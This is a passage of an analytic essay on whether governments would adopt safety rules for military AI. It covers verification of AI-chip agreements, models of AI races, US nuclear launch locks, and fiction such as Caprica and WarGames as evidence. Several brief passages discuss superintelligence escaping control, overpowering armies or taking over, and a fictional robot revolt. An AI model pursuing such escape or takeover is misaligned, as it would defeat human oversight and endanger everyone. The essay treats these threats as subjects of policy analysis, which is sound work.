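Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure includes spending in races where the trade-off appeared, some of which would surely have happened without the trade-off. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home are hard to satisfy because the other side refuses strict inspections.

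The trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets is worse when a weapon resembles civilian technology, when a state can produce it quickly at many sites, and when those sites hold other secrets. By these criteria, military AI should be among the hardest things to inspect. An army can copy software to any base, and an inspector who reads a drone's targeting code may also learn how to fool it.

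### Proposals for checking AI agreements

Researchers are trying to design checks that confirm compliance without exposing anything else. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets as the central political challenge for some of the AI agreements it examines. Under its plan, states would install special monitoring hardware in data centres, the buildings full of chips where companies and governments train and run AI. They would also set up a separate centre, which both sides had checked, to analyse sensitive material without revealing it.

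Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons, rating verification "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same five years. Weapons move around, and armies keep the weapons' workings secret.

Even for data centres, the methods states could use now tend to be the intrusive ones. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive. A less intrusive method, which estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to trusted servers, is still novel. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that states could begin physical inspections immediately, but that these take a lot of labour and cannot monitor continuously. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually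 Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so that neither state has to trust a processor supplied by the other.

Such methods work only on data centres that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight sets of proposals and concluded that finding hidden computing capacity is the part most likely to fail. Satellites can usually spot a facility equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, a common AI chip, by its cooling equipment. A facility with 100 of them fits inside a 12-metre container and does not look unusual. If a state actively hides its chips, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them might escape notice. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips are unaccounted for.

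These limits matter because some proposed agreements would have to cover very small facilities. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China halt dangerous advances in AI. Verification is central to their proposal because the parties do not trust each other. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the parties would have to monitor groups of chips as small as 16 H100s. No satellite could find those, so the agreement would depend on declarations, records of chip sales and informers. The problem gets worse over time as better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a dangerous project needs.

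The satellite figure comes from a single analysis, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten looked only at technical feasibility, not at whether governments would let inspectors in. ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety* warns that China may see a verification deal as a covert way to contain its rise. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, complains that terms such as "safety case" have also served as tools of industrial policy and given export controls "a respectable name". A government that suspects such motives will see the inspections themselves as a loss.

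There are signs of interest on both sides. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a joint study by Chinese and Western researchers, says that verification methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements still need research and testing. In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). Such a channel could help in an emergency, but each side decides what to report through it.

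### AI that endangers its owner

Critics of the race argument reply that it underestimates p, or the harm the accident would do. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the racers' belief that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would overpower the armies of the great powers. If so, they argue, a state that lost control of its superintelligence would be in mortal danger too, and its rivals might attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed and rational states face a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma, and would race only if they expected others to.

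In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model how bad a catastrophe would have to be for two states to pause work on superintelligence instead of racing. They assume that a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes all and there is little technical uncertainty, their formulas imply that both will race when the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, each state will pause if it trusts the other to do so. Above that, both will pause even without that trust.

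If one state is well ahead, it could pause while the state behind races to catch up. A safety rule could then fail because of the weaker state, even though the stronger one wanted to keep it.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that conditions for cooperation could arise in a model of the race that includes cumulative existential risk. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the benefits of racing may be smaller than its supporters think, and that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race.

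The reply is strongest for AI that could escape everyone's control. It is weaker for an ordinary autonomous weapon, whose failures may kill many people without threatening the survival of the state that owns it. The reply also assumes that governments know how dangerous their AI is. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that states act on the risk they perceive, and cite opinion polls, open letters and new safety institutes as signs that the perceived risk is rising. These show growing concern, but not that any government now thinks the danger outweighs the value of winning.

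Experts can't give governments a reliable figure either. The 15 per cent in Roussel and colleagues' model is based on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group of people concerned about AI safety, which tried to list the conditions under which letting AI improve itself would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that the participants were imagining fundamentally different outcomes.

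In the game with two states, one government's mistake is enough to deprive both of the rule's benefits. Suppose p is really 0.10, but one government believes it is 0.03. That government drops the rule, expecting to gain. The other knows the true figure, but once its rival has dropped the rule, its best reply is to do the same, and both end up with −20. If p is 0.20, the better-informed government keeps the rule and still scores −34, because its rival's accident would harm it too.

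Dropping certain rules also makes a government more likely to misjudge p. When an army skips the tests that a safety rule required, it loses its best chance to discover that the weapon is more dangerous than its generals believed.

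## The case that governments have their own reasons to adopt safety rules

An army tests its weapons largely for its own sake, because a weapon that fails can kill the soldiers who rely on it. People who expect governments to adopt safety rules argue from this kind of self-interest. They need to show only that some rules benefit the people who would have to accept them, not that officials care about foreigners or humanity.

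### What a government gains from a rule

Commanders want weapons they can control. Paul Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the first version of the US directive on autonomous weapons. He told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that senior American officers generally want to keep humans in control because they know AI sometimes makes mistakes. Accidents have given them reason to be wary. Armed forces have seldom used the automatic modes of their air defences in combat, but Scharre could still point to the friendly-fire accidents of 2003, when Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft.

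This caution may not last. Singer (2009), in *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, describes how the US armed services long resisted buying unmanned systems before the rapid build-up that MacIver reported. Scharre also thinks that armies will eventually do whatever works on the battlefield. If a rival lets machines make faster but worse decisions, officers who would rather keep a person in charge may feel they have to do the same.

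Allies can make their cooperation conditional on a safety rule. When the United States stationed nuclear weapons in Europe, the Italian government wanted a say in the use of any on its territory, according to the National Security Archive. President Kennedy wondered whether American control over the weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law". Courts could also put pressure on a government, but here the legal pressure came from the president's own doubts, without a judge's intervention.

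A government may also restrain itself so that its enemy will do the same. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) argues that fear of reprisal restrains armies in wartime far more than law does. Early in the Second World War, Hitler held back from bombing British cities because he expected Britain to respond in kind. That restraint collapsed after German bombers hit central London by mistake and Britain retaliated. Enemies can therefore keep a rule without trusting each other, but a mistake can end that restraint. An autonomous weapon could make such a mistake by attacking the wrong target.

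The last reason is habit. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, point out that governments have too little time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every treaty they have signed. Officials work from standing procedures, and once a treaty becomes one of them, following it is the default. Opponents inside the government usually argue about what the treaty means, because it is hard to persuade colleagues to violate it openly. In a defence ministry, a rule that an officer must approve each drone strike would end up in manuals, training courses and contracts, and getting rid of the rule would mean rewriting them all.

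### Whether high compliance means much

Supporters of international rules often quote the lawyer Louis Henkin, who wrote that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law" almost all of the time. Chayes and Chayes are sympathetic, but they note that nobody seems to have produced evidence for this, and that it would be hard to know what to count. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but never violated its borders with Turkey, Jordan or Saudi Arabia, and it is unclear whether a researcher should record this as two breaches and three cases of compliance. The opposite claim, that states break their word whenever it suits them, is just as hard to test.

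Chayes and Chayes therefore adopt the working assumption that states tend to comply with treaties, which they find useful for improving treaties. Habit is one reason they give for it, and another is the way governments make treaties. No state has to sign, and before American negotiators can present a position on arms control, the military chiefs, diplomats, intelligence agencies and others have to agree on it. A treaty that survives this process already serves many of the interests that might later threaten it. Chayes and Chayes think that states that fall short have usually not made a calculated decision to cheat. They also think a treaty can succeed without perfect compliance, as long as its parties find the overall level acceptable.

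Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties but doubt that this means much. They imagine a school board member who supports cuts to music education. She finds that her district's orchestras, which hold 75 per cent fewer rehearsals than they used to, make about as many mistakes at concerts as those in a rival district that has not reduced its support. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, states can achieve high compliance by signing only treaties they would have little reason to break.

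To allow for this, Downs and colleagues look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They give the example of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. The threat of a trade war lasting two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of a permanent one cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

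The history of arms control fits this pattern fairly well. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an agreement in 1972 that froze the number of American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at what the two countries already had or were building. SALT II would have let both countries increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. Later treaties required more, and one cut strategic warheads by 40 per cent. But the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time, so Downs and colleagues are unsure how much of the cut the treaty caused.

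Coe and Vaynman regard the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s as the most ambitious arms agreement ever made, and the one with the most compliance problems. Two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about. They still count the limits on large warships as the period's greatest success. By the standard of Chayes and Chayes they may be right, since a navy with some overweight ships can still be much smaller than one with no limits.

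The argument of Downs and colleagues implies that obedience to a long list of AI rules would prove little if the rules were shallow. A rule requiring engineers to test that a drone won't attack its own side is shallow, because a competent army would do this anyway. A rule requiring the drone to wait for an officer's approval even when the enemy has jammed the radio link is deep. If Downs and colleagues are right, states will avoid deep rules or break them unless somebody can punish violations.

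### The locks on American nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right numbers. It is a safety rule built into a machine, and the US government adopted it for its own most powerful weapons.

The original worry was about allies. Around 1960, a team inspecting bases in Europe saw aircraft ready for take-off with live American nuclear bombs and foreign pilots on board. Accounts differ on the details, but in the best-known version the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a rifle. Kennedy halted further weapons transfers to allies until there were plans to fit locks.

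The US military resisted the locks. Armed forces want nuclear weapons to work whenever a leader authorises their use, and never otherwise. A lock helps prevent a weapon from working without authorisation, but it could also stop the weapon from working when its use is authorised. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and that the weapons in Europe were safe enough. The lock's developers changed its name from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link", hoping to make it more acceptable.

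Kennedy overruled the objections in June 1962. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) contains his order and a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who described four things that a lock might do:

1. Stop one mentally ill person from using a weapon.
2. Satisfy the legal and political requirement of American control.
3. Prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis or a battle.
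4. Make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it.

Wiesner thought the available locks would probably settle the first problem and deter unauthorised use by troops. Only a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tampered with it could fully solve the last problem. He set out five programmes. The smallest covered missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft kept on alert, and engineers could finish it by June 1963. The largest covered every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO, including those held by American forces, and would take until August 1964. Kennedy chose the largest.

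Wiesner also answered the worry about readiness. In an emergency, the government could suspend the rule without removing the locks. Headquarters could give the codes to the American officer guarding the weapons, which would then be as ready to use as before.

In March 1963 the programme received the highest national priority, according to the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). But when two NATO members quarrelled in 1974, the Secretary of Defense learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons still had no locks. Installing them took another two years, so the whole job took fourteen years instead of the roughly two that Wiesner had expected.

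The Air Force's own long-range missiles went even longer without an effective code. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for the Minuteman, a missile launched from underground silos in the United States, until officials had studied a feasibility report. According to a famous anecdote, when the missiles did get a secret launch code, it was 00000000. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, made the story public and said that the Air Force cared more about launching quickly than about preventing an unauthorised launch. In Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the military denies that it ever used such a code.

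Blair (2015) replied with the Air Force's own documents. In a 1973 manual, it told crews to keep the code switches at eight zeros under normal conditions, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. An official history from 1977 describes a programme to remove the code from the launch centres, so that crews could no longer launch on their own and would receive a code only as part of a launch order. The history is stronger evidence than the manual, which alone might only describe how the switches were set when not in use.

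The evidence therefore favours Blair's main point that crews before 1977 already had everything they needed to fire. But the anecdote exaggerates what the zeros did. They only prepared the missiles to accept a launch command, and the crew still had to turn their keys.

The launch centres got an effective code in 1977 because the Air Force wanted to save money. It planned to employ fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts for the rest, so it decided to let one crew member sleep on duty. That broke a rule that two people must always watch each other near nuclear weapons, and the code made up for the lost safeguard. Fear of an unauthorised launch had not been enough to bring in an effective code during the previous fifteen years or so.

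The locks are good evidence that a government will accept a safety rule that strengthens its leader's control. They eventually helped the armed forces too, because commanders could spread weapons out in a crisis without losing control of them. A similar rule for military AI might require a drone to reject orders from outside the chain of command, or let headquarters shut it down. But because the locks took power only from allies, sentries and missile crews, they are no evidence that leaders would accept limits on their own power. The delays also suggest that the armed services may be slow to carry out a rule even when a president wants it.

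### Robots that would refuse an unlawful strike

The US Army has also paid for research on robots that follow rules. As part of this research, the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a program that sits between a robot's decision to fire and its weapon. Engineers would translate the law of war into constraints, using a logic of what is forbidden, permitted or required. Whenever the robot proposed an attack, the governor would check it against the constraints and block it if it broke one.

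Critics objected that a battlefield presents too many situations for anyone to write down. In a 2013 lecture quoted in WORLD's *Teaching U.S. military robots right from wrong*, Arkin answered that engineers need to cover only the situations a particular robot is likely to meet, and that the robot doesn't shoot if it doesn't recognise something. He thought such a robot might behave more humanely than a soldier. But his answer doesn't cover targets that the robot misidentifies with confidence. If the governor classified an ambulance as a troop carrier, its constraints wouldn't stop the robot from firing.

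The Office of Naval Research gave a group of American universities $7.5 million to study moral reasoning in robots. Paul Bello, who directed the office's cognitive science programme, said that rules of engagement and the law of war leave grey areas where people rely on moral common sense. The research was about robots for search and rescue, firefighting and other work outside combat, so it would not have restricted any weapon.

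Arkin's governor got as far as a prototype that ran in simulations, and the naval money funded academic research. There is no public sign that any armed force has put either into a weapon it uses. The grants show that parts of the military were curious about rule-following robots, but not that they were committed to using them. The government showed more commitment to the nuclear locks, when the president ordered the equipment, asked Congress for the money and demanded a schedule for installing it.

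### Two AI rules under Scharre and Lamberth's conditions

Scharre and Lamberth studied attempts to control weapons from antiquity onwards and concluded that success depends on whether states want the restraint and whether it is practical. For states to want it, the weapon's horror must outweigh its military value. For it to be practical, there must be a clear line between what the rule allows and what it forbids, and states must be able to obey the rule in a real war and see whether others do. It helps if only a few states have to agree. Whether the agreement is legally binding seems to make little or no difference.

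These conditions lead to very different forecasts for two possible AI rules. One would require a human to make any decision to launch nuclear weapons. The other would limit how capable military AI could become in general.

| Condition | Human control over nuclear launch | General limit on military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Military value given up | Usually low | High, though uncertain |
| Horror of the thing restrained | Extreme: an accidental nuclear war | Varies from wrongful killing to harmless office software |
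| Clear line | Fairly clear | Unclear |
| Ability to comply | High | Low, because civilian and military AI overlap |
| Verification | Very hard | Very hard for software, easier for large groups of chips |
| States needed | Nine | Many |

Leaders have an obvious reason to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons for themselves, and the United States and China have both endorsed human control of that decision. Leaders also have reason not to trust a machine with it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm, because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Scharre doubts that anyone could train an AI system to make such a judgement reliably, since there are no data on real surprise nuclear attacks. Still, a government that expects an enemy's first strike to kill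 its leaders might want a machine that could retaliate without them.

The rule's weakest point is verification. Scharre and Lamberth expect that a state could not observe what role AI plays in a rival's nuclear command. This matters less than it would for most rules, because a state needs to check on its rival only if its own restraint depends on the rival's. If handing the decision to a machine is dangerous enough, each state does better to keep a person in charge whatever the other does, as in the two-state game when an accident is likely.

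But a government could keep the rule and still let a machine shape the decision. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of an American surprise attack. Intelligence officers had an incentive to file reports even when they had found nothing, so the system ran on worthless data. A leader with ten minutes to decide and no advice except from such a system would have only formal control.

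A general limit on military AI does badly on almost every condition. Armed forces see AI as a technology that could change warfare, so they are reluctant to give up uses whose value they don't yet know. Scharre and Lamberth compare promising not to use AI to promising not to use industrial technology in the late nineteenth century. Much military AI will do dull work such as predicting when an engine needs repair, and it is hard to say where acceptable uses end. Even if inspectors approved a weapon's software, its owner could install a new version after they left.

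States might do better to limit something they can see. They could restrict the chips on which AI runs, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Scharre and Lamberth also suggest that states worried about swarms of intelligent drones could ban all small armed drones, intelligent or not. Cold War treaties similarly banned or limited whole classes of missile, because it was hard to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. A ban on small armed drones would be clear and fairly easy to check, but armies would have to give up a weapon that already numbered in the tens of thousands on the front lines in Ukraine by 2025.

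## Whether fiction can count as evidence about governments

A scriptwriter decided that Colonel Patel in *Caprica* would hurry the robots along when she had good reason to slow down. Sceptics who cite the series still treat her behaviour as evidence that real procurement officers would do the same.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky first used the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, and developed the idea in his essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). More than half the time when he tried to introduce advanced AI, people began by mentioning the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. When he asked them to suppose that someone built a very smart AI, they would bring up the nuclear war that followed in *The Terminator*, as if it had happened on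 another planet much like Earth, though they didn't take the films for prophecies.

Writers choose events because they make a good story. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct and nothing replaces it. Such an extinction may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch. Correcting for such biases would not turn a story into a forecast, because a storyteller has to pick one outcome, while a forecaster can spread probability over several or admit ignorance. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent.

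Every detail a writer adds also makes the plot less likely to come true. Ten independent details, each with an even chance of happening, will all happen about once in a thousand times. This part of the objection only slightly weakens the sceptics' argument, which depends on the ministry's choice being realistic, not on the stolen processor or the dead daughter.

### How far a story should change someone's mind

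Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the objection more exact:

new odds = old odds × P(story | reckless) ÷ P(story | careful)

The odds are the probability that governments are reckless with dangerous technology divided by the probability that they are careful. P(story | reckless) is the probability that somebody would write a story like *Caprica* if real governments were reckless, and P(story | careful) is the probability that somebody would write one if real governments were careful.

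To take invented numbers, suppose a viewer starts out thinking that governments are as likely to be reckless as careful. Television writers need conflict whatever governments are like, so the probability of a story about a reckless government might be 0.9 in both cases. Because the two probabilities are equal, the viewer should still put the chance of recklessness at 50 per cent after watching every episode.

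Writers pay some attention to real governments, so the story might be slightly less likely if governments were careful, with a probability of, say, 0.8. The viewer's estimate should then rise to about 53 per cent. Ten such stories would raise it to about 76 per cent only if their writers had formed their views of government independently, but writers of robot stories borrow from one another. A reviewer quoted in Wiki Caprica's *Pilot* noticed elements of the *Matrix* and *Terminator* films in the first episode.

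An auditor who picked one real arms contract at random and found that officials had skipped the safety tests would have much better evidence than fiction provides. If reckless governments skipped the tests on half of their contracts and careful ones on a tenth, this finding would raise the estimated probability that the government is reckless from 50 to 83 per cent.

For *Caprica*, the two probabilities should be almost equal, because its writers had little freedom over the outcome. *Battlestar Galactica* had already established that people built the Cylons and that the Cylons rebelled. A plot in which a ministry tested the robots for three years and then cancelled the order would have been hard to fit with that history. Repetition of the same disaster is also a deliberate part of the franchise. Battlestar Wiki's *Artificial intelligence* describes three successive civilisations that create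 AI and come into conflict with it.

Ronald D. Moore, one of the creators, and the network both thought that the war in space had put women off *Battlestar Galactica*, so they based the new series on two families. Moore compared it to the soap opera *Dallas*. The commercial decision to focus on families may be why so little of Caprica's government appears on screen.

Yudkowsky allows that fiction can provide some evidence. In a discussion of whether brain-computer interfaces would make people much more intelligent, someone mentioned a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had advanced technology but didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky answered indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending somebody who didn't exist. He could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, for reasons that might or might not include Vinge's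 best forecast. So the evidence is Vinge's opinion, and its strength depends on how much Vinge knew about the subject.

### What people can learn from a story

Philosophers have defended learning from fiction since Aristotle, who thought poetry more philosophical than history because it deals with what might happen instead of what did. In a modern version of this defence, the American philosopher David Lewis found it hard to tell whether there could be a dignified beggar, and thought that a story about one could prove it was possible. *Caprica* might similarly persuade someone that a ministry could order 100,000 robots it didn't understand. However, few people need persuading that this is possible, and the sceptics' prediction is about what governments would probably do.

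Another philosopher, Jerome Stolnitz, argued that the truths people extract from fiction are trivial. A reader of *Pride and Prejudice*, he suggested, learns that pride and prejudice keep attractive people apart. The equivalent lesson from *Caprica* would be that officials with a deadline cut corners, which most viewers already knew.

A story can be more useful when it exposes an assumption that people didn't know they were making. Proposals for safety rules often assume that officials will know when a rule applies. Caprica's ministry doesn't know that the prototype contains a copy of a person, so it might have bought the robots even under a strict ban on sentient weapons. This point would be just as good without the show, and someone who has noticed the assumption can check it against real procurement. Armed forces already use fiction to look for problems they have missed. New America's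 *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) describes the US Marines using science fiction to imagine future wars, and an Army institute modelling threats with graphic novels.

A story can also serve as a thought experiment, a way to hold some facts fixed and work out what would follow. In Patel's case, the question is whether an officer who learned of the theft would slow the project down or speed it up. Viewers who find Patel believable are relying on what they already think about officials. The scene may help them notice those beliefs, but it can't confirm them, because a competent writer could have made an officer who cancelled the order equally believable.

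The most promising defence is that some authors know the institutions they write about. But MacIver, who advised *Caprica*, was an expert on robots. In an interview with ScriptPhD, he discussed advising the series on AI, robotics and neuroscience, and his own research into how intelligence depends on more than the brain. His expertise is a reason to take the robots' bodies seriously, but not the ministry's decisions. When MacIver himself wrote about war robots, he relied on purchasing figures and a congressional hearing instead of the plot. He also asked who would be responsible if a robot killed an innocent person: its designers, the strategists who sent it somewhere it was not designed for, or someone else.

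Even a well-informed story can support several morals. Kirby (2017), in *Political speech in fantastical worlds*, criticises how scholars of international relations use science fiction as an analogy for politics, and defends a more open and ambivalent way of reading it. For example, the 2025 essay on *Caprica* in SFRA Review starts from the fact that one young woman's digital copy became the model for all the Cylons. It concludes that AI developers from similar backgrounds will pass on their biases, especially against queer people, and recommends more diverse hiring. A sceptic could draw a lesson about arms procurement from the same episodes, but that lesson would be no better supported.

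### What Caprica's government does

Even within its own story, *Caprica* doesn't portray the behaviour that sceptics predict, because nobody proposes a safety rule that its officials could refuse. Patel comes closest by overlooking a theft, but that is a matter of criminal law, not a safety rule. A good proposal may be enough for a government that has never considered a rule, but one that has considered and refused it needs a different incentive.

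Most of the events that lead to the robots' revolt also begin outside the government.

| Event | Who causes it | Could a government safety rule have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| A suicide bomber kills about 500 people, including Zoe | Religious extremists | No |
| Daniel installs a stolen processor and a copy of Zoe in the robot | A grieving father, with help from gangsters | Possibly, if inspectors had examined the prototype |
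| The ministry orders 100,000 robots and shortens the deadline | The government | Yes, by requiring tests before purchase |
| Gangsters smuggle robots, some of which reach the extremists | Organised crime | Possibly, if officials had tracked every robot |
| Robots take over jobs that people no longer want | Caprican society | Yes, by limiting civilian use |
| A preacher tells the robots that they will crush their makers | A religious extremist | Probably not |

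The ministry deserves more blame than its single row suggests. Before the theft, Daniel's robot had failed its tests, and the project was late and over budget. The government was considering buying from Vergis, on another planet, which gave Daniel both a business and a personal reason to want the processor. When the defence minister, Joan Leyte, awarded him the contract, she told him the government had never meant to send it off-world. A preference for domestic suppliers is a realistic motive, but it is unrelated to safety.

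Organised crime also interferes with the government directly. In the pilot, according to Wiki Caprica, the lawyer delivers a veiled threat to a defence minister named Val Chambers as part of the bargain for getting the processor stolen. Chambers reacts badly, and gangsters murder him. A viewer could as easily conclude from *Caprica* that organised crime is the main danger to AI policy.

Later in the same fictional history, the colonies do adopt a safety rule. After the first war with the Cylons, they ban AI research over the protests of technologists, and according to Battlestar Wiki, they avoid it throughout an armistice of about forty years. The colonies in the original 1978 series also outlaw fully sentient machines, allowing only drones with limited minds. An optimist could cite this as evidence that governments adopt strict rules after a disaster.

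In a third reading, restrictions are part of the problem. King and Hutnyk's study of the later *Battlestar Galactica* describes the Cylons as servants who came back to destroy their makers, who had tried to restrict their autonomy and rights. One franchise can therefore support the forecasts that governments will ignore safety rules, that they will adopt them after a catastrophe, and that the rules will provoke the machines.

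### A film in which an officer hesitates

In the 1983 film *WarGames*, the US Air Force discovers in a drill that many missile crews will not turn their keys, so it gives control of the launch to a computer. A teenager breaks into the computer, believing he has found a game, and starts a simulation that the generals mistake for a Soviet attack. The computer's designer persuades the commanding general to see whether any missiles land before retaliating, and none do. The computer then tries to launch the American missiles itself, and stops only after learning that nobody can win a nuclear war.

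The general is as useful to an optimist as Patel is to a sceptic, but he is no better as evidence, because the film's plot required the world to survive. A few months after the film opened, Stanislav Petrov made a similar judgement when a real warning system reported incoming missiles. His decision is some evidence of how officers behave, though it is only one case.

*WarGames* probably reflects more real knowledge of the military than *Caprica* does, because its writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, consulted experts. Kaplan (2016) recounts in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* that they asked Willis Ware whether a teenager could really reach a military computer by telephone. Ware was a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation who had helped design software for NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. He told them that NORAD's computer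 was supposed to be closed to outsiders, but some officers left a connection open so that they could work from home at weekends.

The writers also met General James Hartinger, who ran NORAD. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, Lasker remembers Hartinger complaining that the Defense Department kept pressing him to take humans out of the loop so that he could move faster. Hartinger didn't want to, because there had been false alarms. This is only a screenwriter's memory of a conversation decades earlier, but it bears directly on whether armed forces keep safety rules, because it suggests that the commander wanted to keep a safeguard that the department was willing to give up for speed.

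Viewers could not tell which parts of the film were based on such conversations. According to the film newsletter *AMMC #2*, Congress and the media took the hacking seriously but thought the AI was far-fetched. The hacking was credible because Ware knew how officers used the real computer, and he could have shared that knowledge without a film.

### Reagan's question and the 1984 directive

Fiction can also influence what governments do, whether or not it describes them accurately. *WarGames* is the best-documented case in computer security.

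President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Its co-writer Lawrence Lasker, whose parents were old friends of the Reagans, arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan's office. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about nuclear arms talks with advisers and 16 members of Congress, Reagan described the plot in detail. Some of the lawmakers suppressed smiles. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen.

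Vessey told Reagan a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think". The answer came from Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked for the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency. Latham knew that the agency had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and that other countries could one day do the same to the United States. Reagan's question led to 15 months of memos and studies, and then to a classified directive on computer security.

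The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) required agencies to secure any system that handled classified information. It put the director of the NSA in charge of examining government systems for weaknesses and set up a committee to write the detailed policies. The directive doesn't mention *WarGames*. It also replaced an earlier directive on protecting telecommunications, so Reagan's officials were building on existing policy. Kaplan's account, which draws on interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library, makes a good case that the film prompted the studies. But Ware had published a paper on the same danger in 1967, and the film led a president to pay attention to it sooner.

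*WarGames* seems to have been an exception among the films Reagan watched. Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who attended the screening, wrote in The Washington Times (2018) that it was the only film he knew to have influenced Reagan's thinking in office, out of the hundreds they had watched together. He also told MEL Magazine that Reagan watched films for entertainment and had settled his views on nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union long before. Both remarks can be true if the film influenced Reagan's thinking about computer security, which was a new subject to him.

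The directive also met resistance because it gave the NSA a role in protecting private computers, which threatened to bring a spying agency into the daily lives of Americans. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman who campaigned for civil liberties, sponsored a law that overrode the directive. Meanwhile, Congress was writing the first federal laws against hacking, and committees watched clips from the film at their hearings.

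In March of the same year, science fiction had helped to persuade Reagan of a much less sound idea, a shield against nuclear missiles. A council of writers and aerospace professionals, led by the novelists Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle, had proposed it. According to New America, Reagan took language from the council's reports for the speech that announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, better known as "Star Wars", and hardly consulted his own experts. The government spent billions of dollars on the programme, which intercepted very few missiles. Isaac Asimov was among the critics who thought it technically impossible.

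Within a few months, two pieces of science fiction moved the same president, one towards a real weakness and the other towards a weapon that didn't work. Their influence on him doesn't show which was accurate. The difference was that Vessey had people who knew the answer check Reagan's question about hacking, while the White House announced the missile shield first and left scientists to find out whether anyone could build it.

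Some scientists use films to get a warning heard. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work in cinema, calls this "The WarGames Effect". He told MEL Magazine that advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* wanted people to stop giggling at the idea of an asteroid hitting Earth. Such a film contains real expertise, but its makers also have a reason to exaggerate.

### Surveys on science fiction and "killer robots"

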